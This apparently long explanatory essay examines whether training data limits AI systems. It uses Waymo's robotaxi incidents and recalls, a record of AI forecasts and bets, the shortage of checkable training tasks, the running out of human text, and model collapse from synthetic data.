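In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations under review came after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

A low crash rate doesn't settle what a company should do in the meantime. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what rule a company should use to decide when to stop, once it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

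### A power cut, a flood and a hidden police officer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by its own account they crossed thousands of dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars waiting for answers blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service. Waymo had too little experience of a large part of the fleet needing help at once, a problem that no recording of a single junction would show. It responded with an update that gives cars information about power cuts so they can proceed with less help.

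A different weakness showed on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Ferrell (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* that the water swept the car into a creek. Deep water on fast roads is rare, so the software may have had few examples from which to learn the right response, but the filing doesn't give that as the cause. Waymo first used weather restrictions and map changes, rather than retraining, to keep the cars away from places likely to flood while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

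The next case resembles that of the models that learned from accurate routes without learning the map. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. As Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* explains, passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car drove into the junction and collided with another vehicle. The car had recognised the signal but did not treat it as still in force once it could no longer see the officer. Training examples in which officers briefly disappear from view might have helped, or engineers could have programmed the car to remember the instruction. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November.

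Some collisions reveal no obvious gap in what the system has learned. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (Motor1, 2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car had slowed to under 6 mph and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. The NTSB is investigating. No software can stop a car instantly, though better prediction might have made this one approach more slowly.

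### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway roadworks are the best candidate for a gap in the training data. Waymo's cars drove past signs and into closed construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) doesn't separate the two causes. Only a failure to recognise the construction zone would point to missing or unrepresentative training examples.

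The clusters matter because cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same site, whereas two people who misread a closure sign usually do so independently. Like a false rule repeated throughout a training corpus, this is a coherent error, and adding more cars doesn't average it out. Such shared errors also weaken the rule of three, which treats each mile as an independent trial. A million miles on roads without closures provide almost no evidence of how the fleet will behave when one appears.

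Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reported in June that Waymo had restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and updated the software to avoid construction zones. Between 1 October and 6 November, however, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November Waymo tightened its restrictions, but three days later three more cars drove into a coned-off work area.

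California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway service in the rest of the country. Waymo also issued another recall, but was still working on a permanent remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody had reported a collision or an injury from these closed-lane incidents. Waymo doesn't publish all its training data, so outsiders can't tell how many closed lanes the software had learned from, but the June update didn't prepare it for every way road crews close a lane.

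## Predictions that rest on the argument, and how they have fared

If AI systems fail because of their training data, critics should be able to predict what the systems will never learn from it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made such a prediction in a podcast interview in January 2022. His example was that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains something so obvious, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, even if it were a "GPT 5000".

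### The object on the table

GPT-4 came out 14 months later, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that it handled such questions with ease. GPT-4 also accepts pictures, so its success isn't a strict test of learning from text alone. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a test closer to LeCun's claim. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had published everyday questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if there were two and someone adds another. The blogger gave a later version of GPT-3 the same questions, along with similar new ones in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. It did much better than GPT-2.

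LeCun's prediction failed as he stated it. People may seldom write that an object on a table moves when the table does, but they do write about cups on trays and passengers on trains, and a model can apparently work it out by combining such descriptions.

Odd mistakes about everyday physics still occur. Mindgard's *Some AI scribes think it’s impossible to hold a wooden ruler* prints a conversation in which ChatGPT-5.2 Instant answered that a person couldn't hold a ruler level by gripping it near one end, because its centre of mass was 14 cm from the hand and gravity would tip it over. That would be true of a ruler balanced on a single point, as in a textbook problem, but a hand's grip can stop the ruler from tipping. Mindgard sells AI security testing, and a single transcript can't show how common such mistakes are.

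LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs. According to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he now argues that much of industry consists of running physical things such as factories and power grids, where text is often only the interface around the work. This position is harder to refute because a written answer about a table can't test it.

### Bets against fast progress

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* invited anyone who expected AGI soon to bet on a list of milestones. The milestones included a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any, and a score above 80% on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*,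 the sceptics offering the bet would win if no more than one milestone occurred by the end of 2025.

They lost more than a year before the deadline. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 passed the milestone for MATH, a set of competition problems, in September 2024. Both are exams with answer keys, so the dishwashing robot is a much better test of what LeCun says is missing.

Marcus has offered several bets of his own. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk's claims that AGI was near. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stakes of a bet against this prediction to $10 million. Musk, who would have lost the bet, had not accepted it when Marcus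 wrote *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Gary Marcus in December 2024. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* at one point gave him a 17% chance.

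Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, so AI must do at least one of these for him to win. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, still called AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. If AI can't write such books or screenplays, it must complete all eight other tasks, including the scientific discoveries.

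Mathematics may supply a candidate for a scientific discovery. According to Mowshowitz, Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts and how much of the work Alpoge did. Another task on the list, turning published proofs into a form that software can check, now looks much easier than it did in 2024, though the suggested standard is success on 20 papers out of 20.

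Marcus also publishes yearly predictions and grades them himself. *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* claims that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. Some were specific, such as those in *Review of past predictions* (Marcus, 2025) that there would be no AGI in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks. He seems to have been right about both.

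Others are too vague to grade, such as his verdict that GPT-5 was "underwhelming". A critic of his 2024 list proposed comparing each prediction with its opposite to see which fits better. That helps with some vague predictions, but not with his forecast for 2026 that AI valuations "may go up before they fall", which either a rise or a fall would confirm.

Marcus's clearest successes are predictions about reliability. Critics have done worse at predicting what models could not do at all. In November 2025, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and computation would change this. Within a year, models had solved open problems in mathematics, and some of the proofs had been checked with the proof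 assistant Lean. These results don't settle the matter for physics, biology, economics and philosophy, which the essay also named.

### Fast progress that came late or not at all

Optimists have often been wrong about when AI would take over people's jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than humans within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists ten years later. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but the industry as a whole didn't reach that level in that time.

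In early 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars, in which AI agents would join the workforce. Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the agents fell far short of this prediction. One spent fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Programming was the exception, and Newport found nothing comparable to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for other kinds of work.

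Some optimists did much better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI. He described the next few years of AI progress largely correctly, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. He underestimated the pace of some progress, expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda, which hadn't appeared by the time of the review. The reviewer was helping Kokotajlo with his next forecast, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

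In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 90% probability that, by the end of March 2027, agents would be able to complete software tasks of eight hours or more half the time. METR's time horizons passed that threshold in 2026.

Kokotajlo's next forecast was *AI 2027*, which his group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. It predicted that AI agents would improve gradually until 2027, then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would arrive by early 2028. By December 2025 the group had moved its central dates to May 2031 for software that can program on its own and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (Isshiki) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

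Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Malcolm Murray, an expert in AI risk, said that many other people had moved their forecasts later too, because they had noticed how uneven AI's performance was. He thought AI would need many more practical skills for messy, real conditions before a scenario like *AI 2027* could happen.

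### The shortage of tasks with right answers

Few critics now argue only from contradictions in web text. The newer argument accepts that training on checkable tasks works, but holds that there are too few such tasks. Wyclif's Dust's *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), by David Hugh-Jones, sets it out:

1. The internet supplied text about almost every subject at once, so pretraining made models fairly good at many things.
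2. Tasks with right and wrong answers are rarer than text, and people have to build them.
3. Each job needs its own tasks. Much of what a plumber or a lawyer knows is tacit, which means that people acquire it by practice and don't write it down.
4. People don't easily transfer tacit skills from one job to another, so AI probably won't either.
5. Progress will therefore be "a slow grind", with AI learning one field at a time.

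The argument depends mostly on premise 4, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning an occupation takes 10,000 training tasks and that each costs $1,000 to build. One occupation then costs $10 million, and 1,000 occupations cost $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a single year. But if every employer's work is different enough to need its own tasks, building them for a million employers would cost $10 trillion. If skills do transfer, the tasks built for the first few occupations might cover most of what the rest require.

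There is little evidence on whether skill in mathematics transfers to everyday tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which solves research problems in mathematics, came first in ShellBench's everyday tasks but still failed more than a third of attempts. OpenAI may have trained it separately on similar tasks, so its result doesn't prove that mathematical skill carried over.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe another limit that money can't easily remove. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that much of the knowledge that work requires is unwritten and held within organisations, so developers can often gain it only by putting a system to use. Where mistakes are dangerous, they have to do this slowly. Waymo, for example, learned how its cars handle blackouts, floods and closed lanes by running a taxi service. Office software can spread much faster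 than taxis, but somebody still has to notice when its work is wrong.

Essays on the Effective Altruism Forum list reliability, data efficiency (learning from few examples) and continual learning (learning during use) as unsolved problems. The November 2025 essay compares people with AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play. By a generous estimate, a professional player needs 23 years, so AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much play.

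The essay argues that being unable to learn on the job matters most when the world changes. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while its own play stayed the same. AlphaStar dates from 2019, though, and a language model can use a new fact or rule that someone puts in its prompt. How far this can replace learning on the job is unclear, because the model's weights stay the same and it starts each task without what it worked out in the last one.

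Optimists take some of these problems seriously too. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, said in 2023 that he didn't expect language models to disappoint economically, but that if they did, it would be because they were unreliable and people still had to double-check every answer.

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is based largely on interviews with experts who believe that scaling up language models will be enough to produce AGI. Even these experts named hard-to-verify tasks, long tasks, reliability and adaptability as current limits. The institute points out that strategic decisions may take years to show results, and that it is then hard to tell which action caused them.

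Parts of its list are out of date. It describes a lack of original insight as a major shortcoming, which is no longer true in mathematics. It also uses METR's older estimate that time horizons double every seven months, while later estimates are closer to four months.

### When human text runs out

The reply that scale filters out errors depends on a supply of new text. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had worked well as training data and because models can usefully train on the same text several times. They now estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and they expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

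The size of the stock matters less than one might think, because training sets grow exponentially. If the largest set today has D tokens, the stock is S, and training sets grow by a factor g each year, the time left is

t = ln(S/D) / ln g

Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Starting from there, the formula gives these times:

| Stock of text | Years left if training sets grow 2.5-fold a year | Years left if they grow 1.5-fold a year |
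|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.6 | 10.4 |

If the use of training data grows fast, a tenfold larger stock would last only two and a half years longer. Developers can slow that growth by devoting more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, as they have been doing.

Running out of new text would weaken the reply to Brette that more independent sources make the truth easier to identify. It would matter less to Sutton, who never thought that more human text would help, and it would not stop training on checkable tasks. It would do the most harm for obscure facts that only a few documents mention, since training on the same documents again adds no independent evidence.

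### Training models on what models write

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text that models write. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that doing this carelessly degrades later models, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

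Rare material disappears first. Suppose that one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and that a model which copies these frequencies perfectly writes the next corpus of a million documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A lost fact can't come back, because no later model is trained on it. If each generation learns only from the one before, about 73% of such facts are lost after five generations and 84% after ten.

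This requires developers to throw away the human text each time, which they have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, studied what happens when each generation's output joins the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the *i*th batch is only 1/*i* of the total, so it adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The error therefore never exceeds

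1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times that of the first generation. Tests with small language models pointed the same way.

A model can avoid collapse without learning anything new about the world. If it has learned a myth, the documents it writes will only repeat that myth. Synthetic data can add knowledge when something outside the model checks it, but this is limited by the shortage of tasks whose answers can be checked.

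Microsoft trained Phi-4, a fairly small model from December 2024, largely on synthetic data, much of it from GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, but it answered only 3% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. The source of its data isn't the only explanation, because Phi-4 had far less room to store facts and Microsoft had trained it to decline when unsure. Still, the results are what one would expect if synthetic text teaches methods better than facts.

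### AGI in 2050, or automated research in 2027

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median year for AGI of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the expert panel's median forecast puts the chance of that at 80%. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only by some later date.

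The definition also requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. One occupation where AI lags, such as psychotherapy, could therefore delay the date by years. The November 2025 essay gives this same example, because privacy means that models have almost no recordings of therapy sessions to learn from.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz disagrees with its latest update and puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, which implies that the group puts it at 50% or more. So its forecasts for closely related milestones went from 2027 to the early 2030s and back to 2027 in about a year and a half.

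These forecasts aren't directly comparable with the panel's because they concern different achievements. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments that produce a score, the kind of work reinforcement learning suits best. Someone could expect AI to automate this research in 2027 and still doubt that AI will be an excellent therapist in 2040. The AI Futures Project expects the first achievement to lead quickly to the others. That would require automated researchers to find a way for AI to learn jobs without many examples or years of feedback, and critics say nobody knows how to do this.

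A recent METR investigation at Anthropic prompted many of the shorter forecasts. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

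Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. Naam thinks that benchmarks mislead because they favour tasks software can grade. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail, so both he and METR could be right about the companies they studied.

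Naam's case for slow progress would lose its main support if the length of real tasks at OpenAI began to grow as fast as benchmark scores. If the gap between the two kept widening through 2027, the AI Futures Project would have good reason to move its dates back again. Mowshowitz says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to automated AI research existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had tried to slow progress down.

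Evidence against the newer arguments about data would have to come from work that software can't grade. The UK AI Security Institute suggests looking for wins in essay competitions with human judges, and for models that keep learning from experience in ordinary use as well as in laboratory demonstrations. An agent that joined an unfamiliar company and became dependable within a few weeks, without thousands of specially built tasks, would count against both Hugh-Jones's argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's.

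The bet between Marcus and Brundage will end sooner, but which tasks AI fails matters more than who wins. If AI fails only to write the prizewinning books and the screenplays and to make the great discovery, Marcus wins on tasks that hardly any person could do either. The critics would have much better evidence if AI were still inventing court cases in legal briefs or facts in obituaries at the end of 2027.
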